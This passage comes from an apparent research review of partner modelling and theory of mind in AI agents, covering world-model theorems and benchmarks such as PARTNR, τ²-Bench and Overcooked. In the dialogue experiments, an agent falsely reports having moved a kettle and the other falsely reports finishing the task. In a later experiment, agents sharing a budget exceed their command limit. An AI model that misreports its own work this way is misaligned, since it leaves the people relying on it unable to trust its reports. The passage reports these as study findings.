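A model can correctly answer a question about what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. Steele and colleagues didn't test predictions of action. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time on the SimpleToM test but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A model like this might correctly state that the housemate thinks the cup is on the counter, then wrongly predict that she will open the cupboard.

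Much of this gap can be closed without changing the model's weights, which suggests that the model has relevant knowledge but doesn't always apply it. A robot's designer can't assume that the model will do so unprompted. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to choose suitable actions in response. It argues that benchmarks measure only the literal kind, and that an agent can adapt to others without an explicit model of their minds.

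### The world-model theorems

Andreas's argument depends on learning from text that people wrote. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a more general argument that starts from an agent's success at reaching goals. They prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem has the following assumptions:

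- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can observe the state fully.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent follows a fixed rule that selects an action from the history and a goal, with no randomness.
- For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences.

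If p is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an outsider can then calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the housemate has a 30% chance of clearing away a cup whenever the robot leaves the room, and the robot will leave 20 times. If it turns left at the start, it wins if she clears the cup away at most k times. If it turns right, it wins if she clears it away more than k times. When k is 5, the chance of at most five clearances is 42%, so a good robot turns right. When k is 6, the chance of at most six is 61%, so it turns left. An observer can infer the probability of 0.3 from this switch at 6 out of 20, without looking inside the robot.

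If δ is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the error is at most 22 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps and 7 points for goals of up to 101 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error could be 1.5 points even with goals of up to 101 steps, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. They stress that the theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

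#### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, such as a robot that can't see inside a closed cupboard, and to agents that choose some of their actions at random, as many do. The failure rate δ must now be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and nothing could be learned from its choices. With δ = 0.1, p = 0.3 and 100 repetitions, the new bound on the error is about 7 points.

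The result for hidden states is limited because its goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. The best strategy in the proof is to choose the right first action and then move at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

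### Whether the theorem extends to people

The theorem suggests a short argument that a capable agent needs no special component for people:

1. A capable general agent encodes how its environment changes.
2. People are part of its environment.
3. Therefore, it encodes how people behave.

The claim about capable agents holds only under the theorem's assumptions, and several of these fail in a shared home. The robot can't return to the state before it broke a cup, or before the housemate learned that it moves cups around. The housemate's behaviour also changes as she gets used to the robot, which is the non-stationarity problem from the previous section.

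Oliehoek and colleagues' method of adding the full history to the state would solve some of this. But it breaks two other assumptions, because the agent can never return to an earlier history and the number of possible histories has no limit. The method works when the other person has a short memory, like a tit-for-tat player. It doesn't help when the housemate responds to the robot's policy itself, as she did after seeing its settings in the app.

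The claim that people are part of the environment is reasonable if the agent has to reach goals around people. But most of the robots described earlier worked alone, and the theorem implies nothing about whether such robots have learned how people behave.

Even when every assumption holds, the agent needs to encode only the folded transition function. How much that function reveals about the housemate depends on what the state includes. Suppose the state includes only the positions of people and objects, and the housemate has seen the robot move the cup in 70% of cases. The function then gives a 70% probability that she goes to the cupboard and a 30% probability that she goes to the counter. The robot would make the same prediction whether or not she was in the room when it moved the cup.

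A designer could add a person's belief about where a cup is to the state as a hidden variable. Cifuentes's version of the theorem might then apply, but only if the robot succeeds at goals about that variable, such as making the person believe that the cup is in the cupboard. Household benchmarks such as BEHAVIOR instead check where the cups are.

### Predicting behaviour and representing a mind

A robot could use a simple rule to predict where the housemate will look, such as that people look for things where they left them. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. In every case, she left the cup on the counter and the robot moved it to the cupboard.

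| What happened | Where she looks | "Where she left it" | "Where she last saw it" | Tracking her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was out | Counter | Counter | Counter | Counter |
| She watched the robot | Cupboard | Counter | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| She was out, but the robot sent her a message about the cup | Cupboard | Counter | Counter | Cupboard |

All three methods succeed in the original story, so success there doesn't show that a robot represents her belief. The methods' results differ in the other two cases. But a designer could add a rule about messages, then another for what she hears from a friend, and eventually match the predictions of a robot that tracks her belief.

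At that point, it may be hard to say whether the robot has many rules or a representation of her mind. Wright and Leyton-Brown's difficulty applies, since a rule that doesn't mention beliefs may be equivalent to one that does. How the robot handles new cases can help tell the two apart. If seeing, hearing and reading all update one variable, and the robot uses it to predict both where she will look and what she will tell a guest, then a new source of information needs only one new link, whereas a robot with separate rules would need a new rule for each kind of behaviour.

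Steele and colleagues found some evidence of a shared variable. A model used largely the same value slot when the text stated a character's belief and when the model had to infer the belief from what the character saw. Changing which painter the character had seen changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. But the models only had to report a colour, so the experiment tests what affects such a variable better than it tests how the variable affects predicted behaviour.

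### Learning to recognise an opponent

An agent can also learn to respond to others without any human text. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

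Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

The researchers used two learning algorithms. A2C is a standard method that treats other agents as part of the environment. *Predictive policy improvement* trains a network to predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards, then simulates 15 rounds ahead to choose a move. It is a practical version of the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues proposed. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

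The agents ended up defecting in two variations of the experiment. In one, they trained only against another learning agent, without the varied programs. In the other, they still played against the programs but received a description of their opponent at the start of each game. Both changes removed the need to identify an opponent during play.

#### How extortion led to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result through *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for an opponent but gives the extorter most of the benefit. For example, an extorter might cooperate 80% of the time after its opponent cooperates and always defect after its opponent defects. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points in the next round. The opponent does best in the long run by continuing to cooperate, which earns it 0.6 points per round.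 The extorter earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points per round, more than it would from mutual cooperation.

Extortion works only on an opponent that adapts, and the researchers tested how it develops in stages:

1. They trained an agent against the varied programs. It learned to identify each one and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent responded to pressure by cooperating more.
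3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and further training strengthened this tendency.

The two extorters settled on cooperation with predictive policy improvement. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random starting conditions.

The agents acquired a useful partner model that nobody had designed. But the programs they had to identify had no goals or beliefs, and an agent could tell many of them apart by tallying their responses. Weis and colleagues measured the agents' choices and didn't probe their networks, so the agents may still have been level-0. The results show that an agent can adapt to an opponent, and even exploit the way it adapts, without being built with a component for modelling its mind. However, the game had only two actions, and a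 person in a kitchen has many more to choose from.

### Language models in a colour-matching game

In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of partner models in a richer setting. Two players in a simulated world had to change the colours of four boxes to match four others. One player had an axe and the other a pickaxe, and the game was designed so that neither could finish alone. The language models could move, use objects, talk and write private notes, but had no separate component for modelling their partner.

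The researchers recorded 176 sessions between two copies of the same model and 77 sessions between a model and one of 27 people. Other language models then marked five behaviours in the records: considering the partner's knowledge or abilities, planning around the partner's actions, reflecting on one's own actions, asking for clarification, and attributing unstated thoughts or feelings to the partner. The models in the sessions showed all five with both kinds of partner. They most often reflected on their own actions and least often attributed thoughts or feelings to the partner, which the researchers labelled theory of mind.

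More attention to the partner didn't reliably go with more success. In the table, the signs of attention come from all the sessions, but the completion rates and times come only from those between two copies of a model:

| Model | Signs of attention to the partner | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Moderate | 97.9% | 8.4 minutes |
| MiniMax-M2 | Lowest | 96.3% | 8.5 minutes |
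| Qwen3-Coder | Highest for planning around the partner and asking for clarification | 50% | 23.2 minutes |

MiniMax-M2 often tried to do the task alone and repeated work its partner had already done. Qwen3-Coder tried to divide the work but lost track of which tools it had. In this game, keeping track of the task seems to have mattered more than talking about the partner. This doesn't show that modelling the partner is useless, because the three language models differ in many other ways and the game's 30-minute limit was generous.

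Shaji and colleagues describe the behaviours as emergent because nobody trained the models specifically to show them. But they prompted each agent to be "perceptive of the actions of your collaborator" and to help the collaborator understand the task. A later section covers how often planners mention a partner unprompted. The markings of these behaviours are also uncertain, because their agreement with a single human annotator ranged from fair to substantial.

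The main difficulty is that the markings rely heavily on what the agents said and wrote. An agent might write that its partner seems confused and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers could test this by changing the agent's representation of its partner's belief mid-game, as Steele and colleagues did with Anna's cup. If the agent then took its axe somewhere else, its actions would depend on that representation.

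## What goes wrong when the agent shares a task

Suppose the robot and its housemate are clearing up together after dinner. The robot has the same components as before, but she is now changing the kitchen too. Four kinds of failure are common:

| Failure | Example | Likely source in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the partner's work | Both go to fetch the same cup | Planning: it picks the best action for an agent working alone |
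| Acting on a stale belief | It goes back for a plate that she has already moved | Belief: it assumes that nothing moves unless it moves it |
| Blocking or racing | Both try to fill the last space in the dishwasher | World model: it predicts the result of its own action, not of both actions together |
| Leaving out the partner's step | It can't wash a pan, so it keeps trying or stops with the pan still dirty | World model: it has no record of what she can do |

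One mistake can have several causes. If the robot goes back for the plate, it may have had no way of knowing that she moved it, its camera may have missed the empty table, or it may have seen the table and failed to correct its belief, as in the belief inertia described earlier. *TandemBench* (2026), a test of coordination decisions, sorts its questions by what the agents have to coordinate: the order of work, handoffs, work done in parallel, and limits such as counter space. These groups overlap, and a low score in one doesn't identify the cause.

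The robot could avoid many of these failures while remaining level-0. It could look at the table again before setting off, or keep a list of chores that only she can do.

### The PARTNR benchmark

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, created 100,000 household tasks for a simulated robot and a simulated human in 60 houses. There are four types of task:

- **Constraint-free:** either agent can do any part, such as moving dirty plates to the sink.
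- **Spatial:** objects have to be in a particular arrangement, such as books next to each other on a shelf.
- **Temporal:** the order matters, for example when the candles must leave the table before the plates arrive.
- **Heterogeneous:** the robot can't do some of the steps, such as washing dishes.

A language model wrote the tasks and the programs that check them, and the simulator filtered out impossible tasks. People corrected 1,000 examples, which the model then adapted to other houses. The checking programs examine the whole episode, because the final state can't show whether the candles were taken off the table first.

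In the main tests, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, chose the robot's actions in a ReAct loop. It read its previous actions and a text description of the known rooms, furniture and objects, then picked a skill such as opening a cupboard. A second copy of the model controlled the simulated human.

Chang and colleagues varied the set-up to find out where the failures came from. In all the versions below, the agents had to search for objects:

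| Set-up | Success | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, perfect skills and perception | 73% | 2,519 |
| Two agents, one planner for both | 74% | 2,298 |
| Two agents, separate planners | 73% | 3,295 |
| Separate planners, learned skills | 57% | 6,495 |
| Separate planners, learned skills, perception from cameras | 30% | 12,491 |

The last row shows the benchmark's best-known result, in which the system solved 30% of tasks without privileged information from the simulator, compared with 93% for people. Most of this 63-point gap has little to do with the partner. Learned skills account for 16 points and perception from cameras for another 27, although the effect of poor perception might have been different with perfect skills. The other 20 points separate people from a planner with perfect skills and perception. Coordination can't explain much of that, since a single planner in charge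 of both agents did only one point better than two separate planners. The planners often skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or put objects on the wrong furniture.

The figure for people is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had people try the tasks before the tests and removed any that nobody solved in six attempts.

Coordination affected speed much more than success. Two agents with separate planners took 43% more steps than two agents with a shared planner, and 31% more than one agent alone. Actions that didn't advance the task, such as redoing the partner's work or moving an irrelevant object, rose by 300% compared with a single agent.

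Those extra steps measure the total effect of planning separately, and the lack of a partner model is only one part of it. The shared planner knows what both agents are doing and also decides what both will do next. A separate planner that knew its partner's intentions perfectly would still have to respond to them, because it could not control them. The next section describes a later test in PARTNR that changes only the information about the partner.

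Success was 20% lower on heterogeneous tasks and 27% lower on temporal tasks than on tasks without constraints. The drop on heterogeneous tasks would make sense if planners forget which steps belong to the partner. The larger drop on temporal tasks shows that the planners also had trouble with ordering, which is also difficult for an agent working alone.

### Trials with people

Chang and colleagues then recruited 129 people to do the tasks in the simulator, using a keyboard and mouse. Some worked alone and some in pairs, with one person controlling the human figure and the other the robot. Others worked with a robot controlled by a language model, either the 70-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's successful runs.

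| Team | Success | Simulation steps | Work done by the robot | Actions that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and larger model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and smaller model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% | 13% |

Adding a second person reduced the number of steps by 22%. Adding a robot instead increased it, by 13% with the smaller model and 40% with the larger one, even though the robot did some of the work. The success rate stayed above 90% because people adapted to the robot's mistakes.

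The robot's thinking time probably matters more to the delay than repeated work does. The smaller model runs 8.6 times faster, and teams that used it finished about 800 steps sooner. Its plans were probably not much better, because the two versions needed almost the same number of steps (3,229 and 3,295) when both agents were language models. Repeated work doesn't explain the delay, because two people wasted a larger share of their actions than either human-robot team and still finished first.

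Speed doesn't fully explain the delay, because people with the faster robot were still slower than people alone. On average, these teams picked up their first object sooner than a person working alone (after 2,165 steps, compared with 2,459) but then took more than twice as long to finish. The robot evidently helped with the search, and the delay came later, when the two had to divide and complete the work. The trials don't show whether people spent that time waiting, correcting the robot or checking what it had done.

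### Letting the agents talk

In theory, communication can remove much of the difficulty, because two agents that could freely share everything they saw could plan as a single agent with two bodies. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) added text messages to PARTNR to test whether language models get this benefit.

In the test, a robot and a humanoid start in different rooms, and each keeps a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. In one version, an agent must choose between sending a message and acting. In another, it can do both at the same time.

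To measure whether the two agents' records of the world come to agree, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür divide the number of items in both records by the number in at least one. They do this first with what each agent has observed, then again after adding everything mentioned in the messages it has received. If each agent has seen four objects and two of them are in both records, agreement is 2/6, or 0.33. If the robot then tells the humanoid about an object that only the robot has seen, agreement rises to 3/6, or 0.5. If the robot instead mentions an object that neither has seen, the humanoid's record gains an item that the robot's doesn't have, and agreement falls to 2/7, or 0.29.

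The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. "Same choice" is how often both agents picked the same action and the same target when they planned at the same time:

| Messages | Success | Same choice | Agreement from observation | Agreement including messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Each costs an action | 53% | 1.5% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Free | 41% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.61 |

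Messages almost eliminated duplicated choices, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Success also fell with two other models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 points for Mistral Large. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the study reports 80 episodes for the Sonnet comparison, but no whole number of successes out of 80 produces the success rates it gives for Sonnet. Those rates would fit 51 episodes.

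Duplication may have been useful as a backup. Two silent agents that explored the same rooms and pursued the same objects wasted effort, but if one missed something, the other might still deal with it. Agents that talked divided the work and then depended on each other's reports, which were often wrong. When sending a message used up an action, neither agent had seen 66% of the items mentioned. Only 12% were known to the sender and new to the receiver. When the researchers left out the unseen items, messages raised agreement by 0.19 instead of lowering it by 0.15.

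In one episode, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them all on a chair. At the start, the robot wrongly reported that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid had looked for the kettle without success, but it accepted the report. When the robot later wrote that it couldn't find the kettle, the humanoid replied that this phase was already complete. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid finally reported putting the kettle on a chair. They had met none of the task's conditions, while a silent pair met 83% of them.

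This failure belongs to the belief component, because the humanoid treated a message as certain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot has already moved the kettle, and that it reports success 90% of the time when it has and 30% of the time when it hasn't (these numbers are invented). After the report, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

so the humanoid should check the entryway. It could estimate these rates by keeping a tally of how often the robot's reports turn out to be wrong.

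The measure of agreement adds an object mentioned in a message to the receiver's record but not to the sender's, so two agents that both believe in a kettle that isn't there count as disagreeing. The unseen items also include real objects that the agents were only planning to look for. The results are therefore better evidence that the messages had little basis in what the agents had seen than that the agents' beliefs diverged.

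Clumsy movements can't explain the lower success, because the agents' physical skills worked perfectly. The cost of messages can't explain it either, because the agents did no better when messages were free. It's harder to say how much a partner model would help. The agents mentioned things their partner already knew slightly more often than if they had chosen at random from their own records, and more so when messages were free. That suggests they paid little attention to what the partner knew, although a message about a shared plan will naturally mention shared objects. The false report about the kettle was a mistake about the robot's own action, so a better model of the humanoid wouldn't have prevented it.

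### Guiding a user who also acts

Technical support depends on steps that only the customer can take. If a customer abroad has no mobile data, the assistant can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off aeroplane mode on the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such cases. In its 114 telecom tasks, a language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for reading and changing a simulated phone. A program checks at the end whether the phone works.

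The test has three modes, which help separate reasoning errors from coordination errors:

- **Default:** the assistant and the user each control their own tools and have to talk to each other.
- **No-User:** the assistant gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools, including the phone's.
- **Oracle Plan:** the assistant gets the correct sequence of steps, but the user still has to carry out some of them.

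The scores below are for two models from 2025. The No-User figures come from adding the reported differences to the Default scores.

| Model | Default | No-User | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | 67% | 25 points |

Even when GPT-4.1 controlled everything, it failed about half the tasks, so much of its difficulty was in working out what to do. Both models did better with the Oracle Plan than in Default mode, and o4-mini gained more from it. Long tasks were hard with or without a user. In Default mode, success was close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions. The advantage of working without a user shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones.

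The drops of 18 and 25 points come from involving the user, and a missing partner model is only one possible reason for them. In No-User mode, the assistant doesn't have to ask what is wrong, explain anything or wait for a reply. It is also told what counts as success, and there is no user to make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review 50 telecom conversations, and in three of them (6%) the simulated user made an error that prevented the assistant from succeeding. If that rate is typical, such errors could account for up to a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop.

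Assistants also tended to do better when the user was a patient office administrator than when the user was an anxious retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. *τ²-bench*, an article by Sierra, the company behind the test, concludes that agents must explicitly model the user as an actor and reason about the user's abilities. The comparison of modes can't establish this, because clearer instructions or better general reasoning might also have reduced the gap.

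#### Where current models stand

The original scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 98.0% on the telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the user, as in the original study. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists 99.1% for the two leading models, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated.

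At a score of 99.1%, all failures combined account for less than one percentage point, so ordinary training can teach language models to guide this kind of user. It is unclear from the scores whether the models now represent the user's knowledge, give clearer instructions or have simply become better at following support procedures.

A simulated user is also easier to work with than many real ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites earlier findings that many simulated users are too cooperative. On retail tasks from an older version of the benchmark, changing only the model that played the customer raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. To isolate this effect, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with real people and keeps the assistant and the scoring the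 same.

Performance also depends on how the agent and the user communicate. In *τ-Voice*, assistants handle retail, airline and telecom tasks in live speech. With background noise and varied accents, they kept only 30–45% of the ability shown in text. The speech systems may differ from the text ones in other ways, but a gap this large shows that a near-perfect score depends heavily on clean, typed messages.

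#### When the partners are copies of one model

Coordination can also fail between parts of the assistant. Yang and Shi divided its work among three copies of the same model: one planned and talked to the customer, one used the database, and one advised on company policy. Across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, this team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent.

Part of the problem was that the planner lacked a very simple model of its partner. It never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. The team also often used up its limit on generated text. In the two comparisons where earlier research predicted that a team would help, the team without this limit at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the usual cost. The experiment didn't test whether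 the planner would have done better with the tool descriptions, which cover what a partner can do rather than what it thinks.

### Missing information or poor reasoning

An agent that acts on a stale belief may have reasoned badly or lacked the information it needed. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) separates these explanations by hiding a single fact. In one experiment, three teams make, undo and restore changes to a shared setting, and a language model has to work out which version is current. When the last event, which determines the answer, is hidden, three different histories produce the same log, so any method of choosing will be right a third of the time on average.

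The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When the event was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, and longer reasoning, majority votes and separate reviewers did not raise the score significantly above chance. Adding one sentence that described the event brought the score back to 40. The model could evidently do the reasoning, so the failures came from the missing information. We could test the robot in the kitchen the same way, by telling it that the housemate has moved the plate and seeing whether it still goes back to the table.

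Heng also changed some of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench so that something silently undid a change after the agent made it. Agents whose actions were checked only against company policy scored 0.07, because they treated the job as done. After a single notice that the change was gone, they redid it in all 15 episodes. Evidently, an agent can score well on the standard tasks and still fail when something changes that it can't see.

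An agent with neither a notice nor a partner model can often look again. Heng's proof that more reasoning can't help applies only to agents that make no further observations. If the agent's world model gave every completed change a small chance of being undone, the agent would have a reason to check before closing the case. This is folding in, and it works here if checking takes little effort.

More information doesn't always prevent agents from racing each other. In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials without a running total, and in four out of five when they could see one. Each run seemed justified to the agent that made it, and no agent was responsible for the total. When the program around the agents refused the 21st run, the team stayed within the limit every time. This solution changes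 the environment rather than the agents, so no agent has to predict what the others will do.

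## Whether adding a model of the partner helps

In theory, an accurate partner model should never make an agent's plans worse, because the agent can use better predictions to choose better actions and ignore any predictions it doesn't need. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe the solutions of their interactive POMDPs as at least as good as those of a POMDP that treats the other agent as part of the environment, and usually better. Their evidence is a set of values calculated for the two-player tiger game, in which the player knows far more about its partner than a robot knows about a housemate: it already knows the other player's hearing, payoffs and planning horizon, and is unsure only of its beliefs.

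In the tiger game with two actions left, the whole gain from modelling the other player comes from knowing that they will behave differently on the last turn. A level-0 player could get the same gain by using different odds for the other player's actions on each turn. Tracking the other player's beliefs starts to help only when there are three actions left.

### The cost of nested models

To predict a partner, a level-1 agent has to work out what each of its models of that partner would do, which means solving about M POMDPs if it considers M models. At level 2, each of those models contains M models of the agent, and reasoning to level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models at each level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3. If the nesting has no limit, no program can calculate an exact solution.

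Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest approximating the calculation with a particle filter, in which each sample would pair a state of the world with a model of the partner. The systems described below shrink the problem further by keeping a short list of guesses about the partner or a single summary of its likely reasoning.

Deeper reasoning can also be wrong for a particular partner. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A robot that expects the other to drive straight on will wait. This works if the other does drive on, but if both reason this way, both wait. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that such mismatches in depth impair coordination between language agents. It proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth of reasoning from their past interactions, then uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action.

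### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Tests of partner models often change several things at once. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated three of them in PARTNR, the benchmark of household tasks for a robot and a simulated human:

- **Seeing the partner.** While the agents are in the same room, each reads a short description of what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. It also receives whatever the other can see at that moment.
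- **Sharing knowledge.** When the agents are in the same room, a program merges their records of where objects are. The merged record doesn't show which agent an item came from.
- **Predicting the partner.** Each time an agent plans, it has to write down the partner's next action before it chooses its own.

A planner can do all of this without attributing goals or beliefs to its partner, so a level-0 agent could use any of these additions. The researchers ran all eight combinations with four language models on the same 1,000 tasks. The same model controlled both agents, which could not send each other messages. Here are the results for DeepSeek V3.2 without required prediction:

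| Information | Success | Unnecessary work | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 38.2% | 3,857 |
| Sharing knowledge | 82.2% | 34.8% | 2,951 |
| Seeing the partner | 83.6% | 28.1% | 3,112 |
| Both | 82.4% | 27.5% | 2,794 |

Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. Sharing knowledge mainly saved time, shortening episodes by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with almost no effect on success. These two models were only slightly faster with both kinds of information than with one.

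The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with shared knowledge alone. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, and it took 17% more steps. When it could also see its partner, it succeeded 62.3% of the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not tell that its partner was already handling the objects in its record, so it treated them as new work. If so, labelling each item with its source might help, but they did not test this.

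Two agents can do the same job even when they know where everything is. When the researchers gave the two Llama models complete knowledge of every object, the larger model still did 86% as much unnecessary work as before, and the smaller one 94%.

### Why required prediction lowered success

Required prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the change in percentage points:

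| Language model | Neither | Sharing | Seeing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | +1.9 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.2 | −2.4 |

The largest drop was DeepSeek's, from 82.3% to 75.2%. Szlatincsán and colleagues explain this as *premature commitment*, in which the agent acts on its prediction of what its partner will do instead of on what it observes. For example, the robot might predict that the housemate will take the last plate, count the plate as dealt with and stop working. If she fetches a glass instead, the plate stays on the table.

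Two findings support this account. Unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents seem to have left jobs to each other more often. DeepSeek also lost less when its predictions were better. Its robot named the right type of action 27.9% of the time with no extra information and 49.0% with both kinds, while the loss in success shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points. Gemini followed this pattern loosely, and the Llama models did not follow it.

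Those accuracy figures are also generous, because they count naming what the partner is already doing as correct. When only the partner's next action counted, accuracy fell by more than a third on average. The best result in the main tests was 35.4%.

Acting on predictions this poor is risky, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the robot loses 1 point if it fetches a plate that the housemate would have taken, and 10 points if nobody takes the plate (the numbers are invented). If p is the probability that she takes it, the robot loses p points on average by fetching it and 10(1 − p) by leaving it. Leaving it is better only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that gave her a 50% chance of taking the plate would fetch it or look again. An interactive POMDP would use the prediction this way, but the planners in PARTNR had to name a single action with no probability attached, so the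 PARTNR result doesn't contradict the theory.

Required prediction may have lowered success for reasons other than premature commitment. The instruction to predict made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's abilities. The planners could write at most 250 tokens at each step, so reasoning about the partner may have left less room for planning their own work. A control test in which the planner had to predict something irrelevant would help separate these effects from premature commitment. Required prediction also lowered success when the Llama models knew where everything was, so missing information about objects isn't the whole explanation. In that test, however, the larger model lost only 1.6 points when it couldn't see its partner's actions and 0.6 points when it could.

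Planners also mention their partner without being told to. With no extra information, the robot mentioned its partner in 9.8% of planning steps with the smaller Llama model, 13.3% with the larger one, 30.4% with Gemini and 39.1% with DeepSeek. The four models rank in the same order by success rate. Requiring predictions about the partner raised these figures to between 55% and 100%, but success fell. The stronger models may mention their partner more because they follow the whole situation better, and telling a model to mention its partner doesn't give it that ability.

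Each combination ran only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The consistent direction is better evidence. If the 16 comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times, but they share models and tasks, so they aren't fully independent. The agents had perfect movement skills and perfect information about the objects in view, and a language model played the human.

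The experiment tested only one way of using a partner model. The agents shared a goal, had no training in prediction, and predicted actions rather than beliefs. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may make better predictions or rely on them more selectively.

### Training an agent to predict its partner

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict its partner's reasoning. Before the agent writes anything, it generates ten vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for what the partner is probably thinking. Training works as follows:

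1. A copy of the model plays the partner and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program takes the copy's activations at ten points in that text.
3. The agent sees only its own side of the game and generates ten vectors.
4. Training adjusts the agent to bring its vectors closer to the partner's.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(agent's vector k, partner's vector k)

where cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The agent gets no reward for doing well in the game. At test time it can't see the partner's reasoning, so it generates its own ten vectors and then plans with them in its context.

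The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives average scores over three kitchens:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no instruction about the partner | 94.7 |
| Prompted to consider the partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Majority vote among three ordinary attempts | 98.7 |
| Estimates the partner's depth of reasoning | 98.9 |
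| Trained to generate the vectors | 106.7 |
| Told the partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

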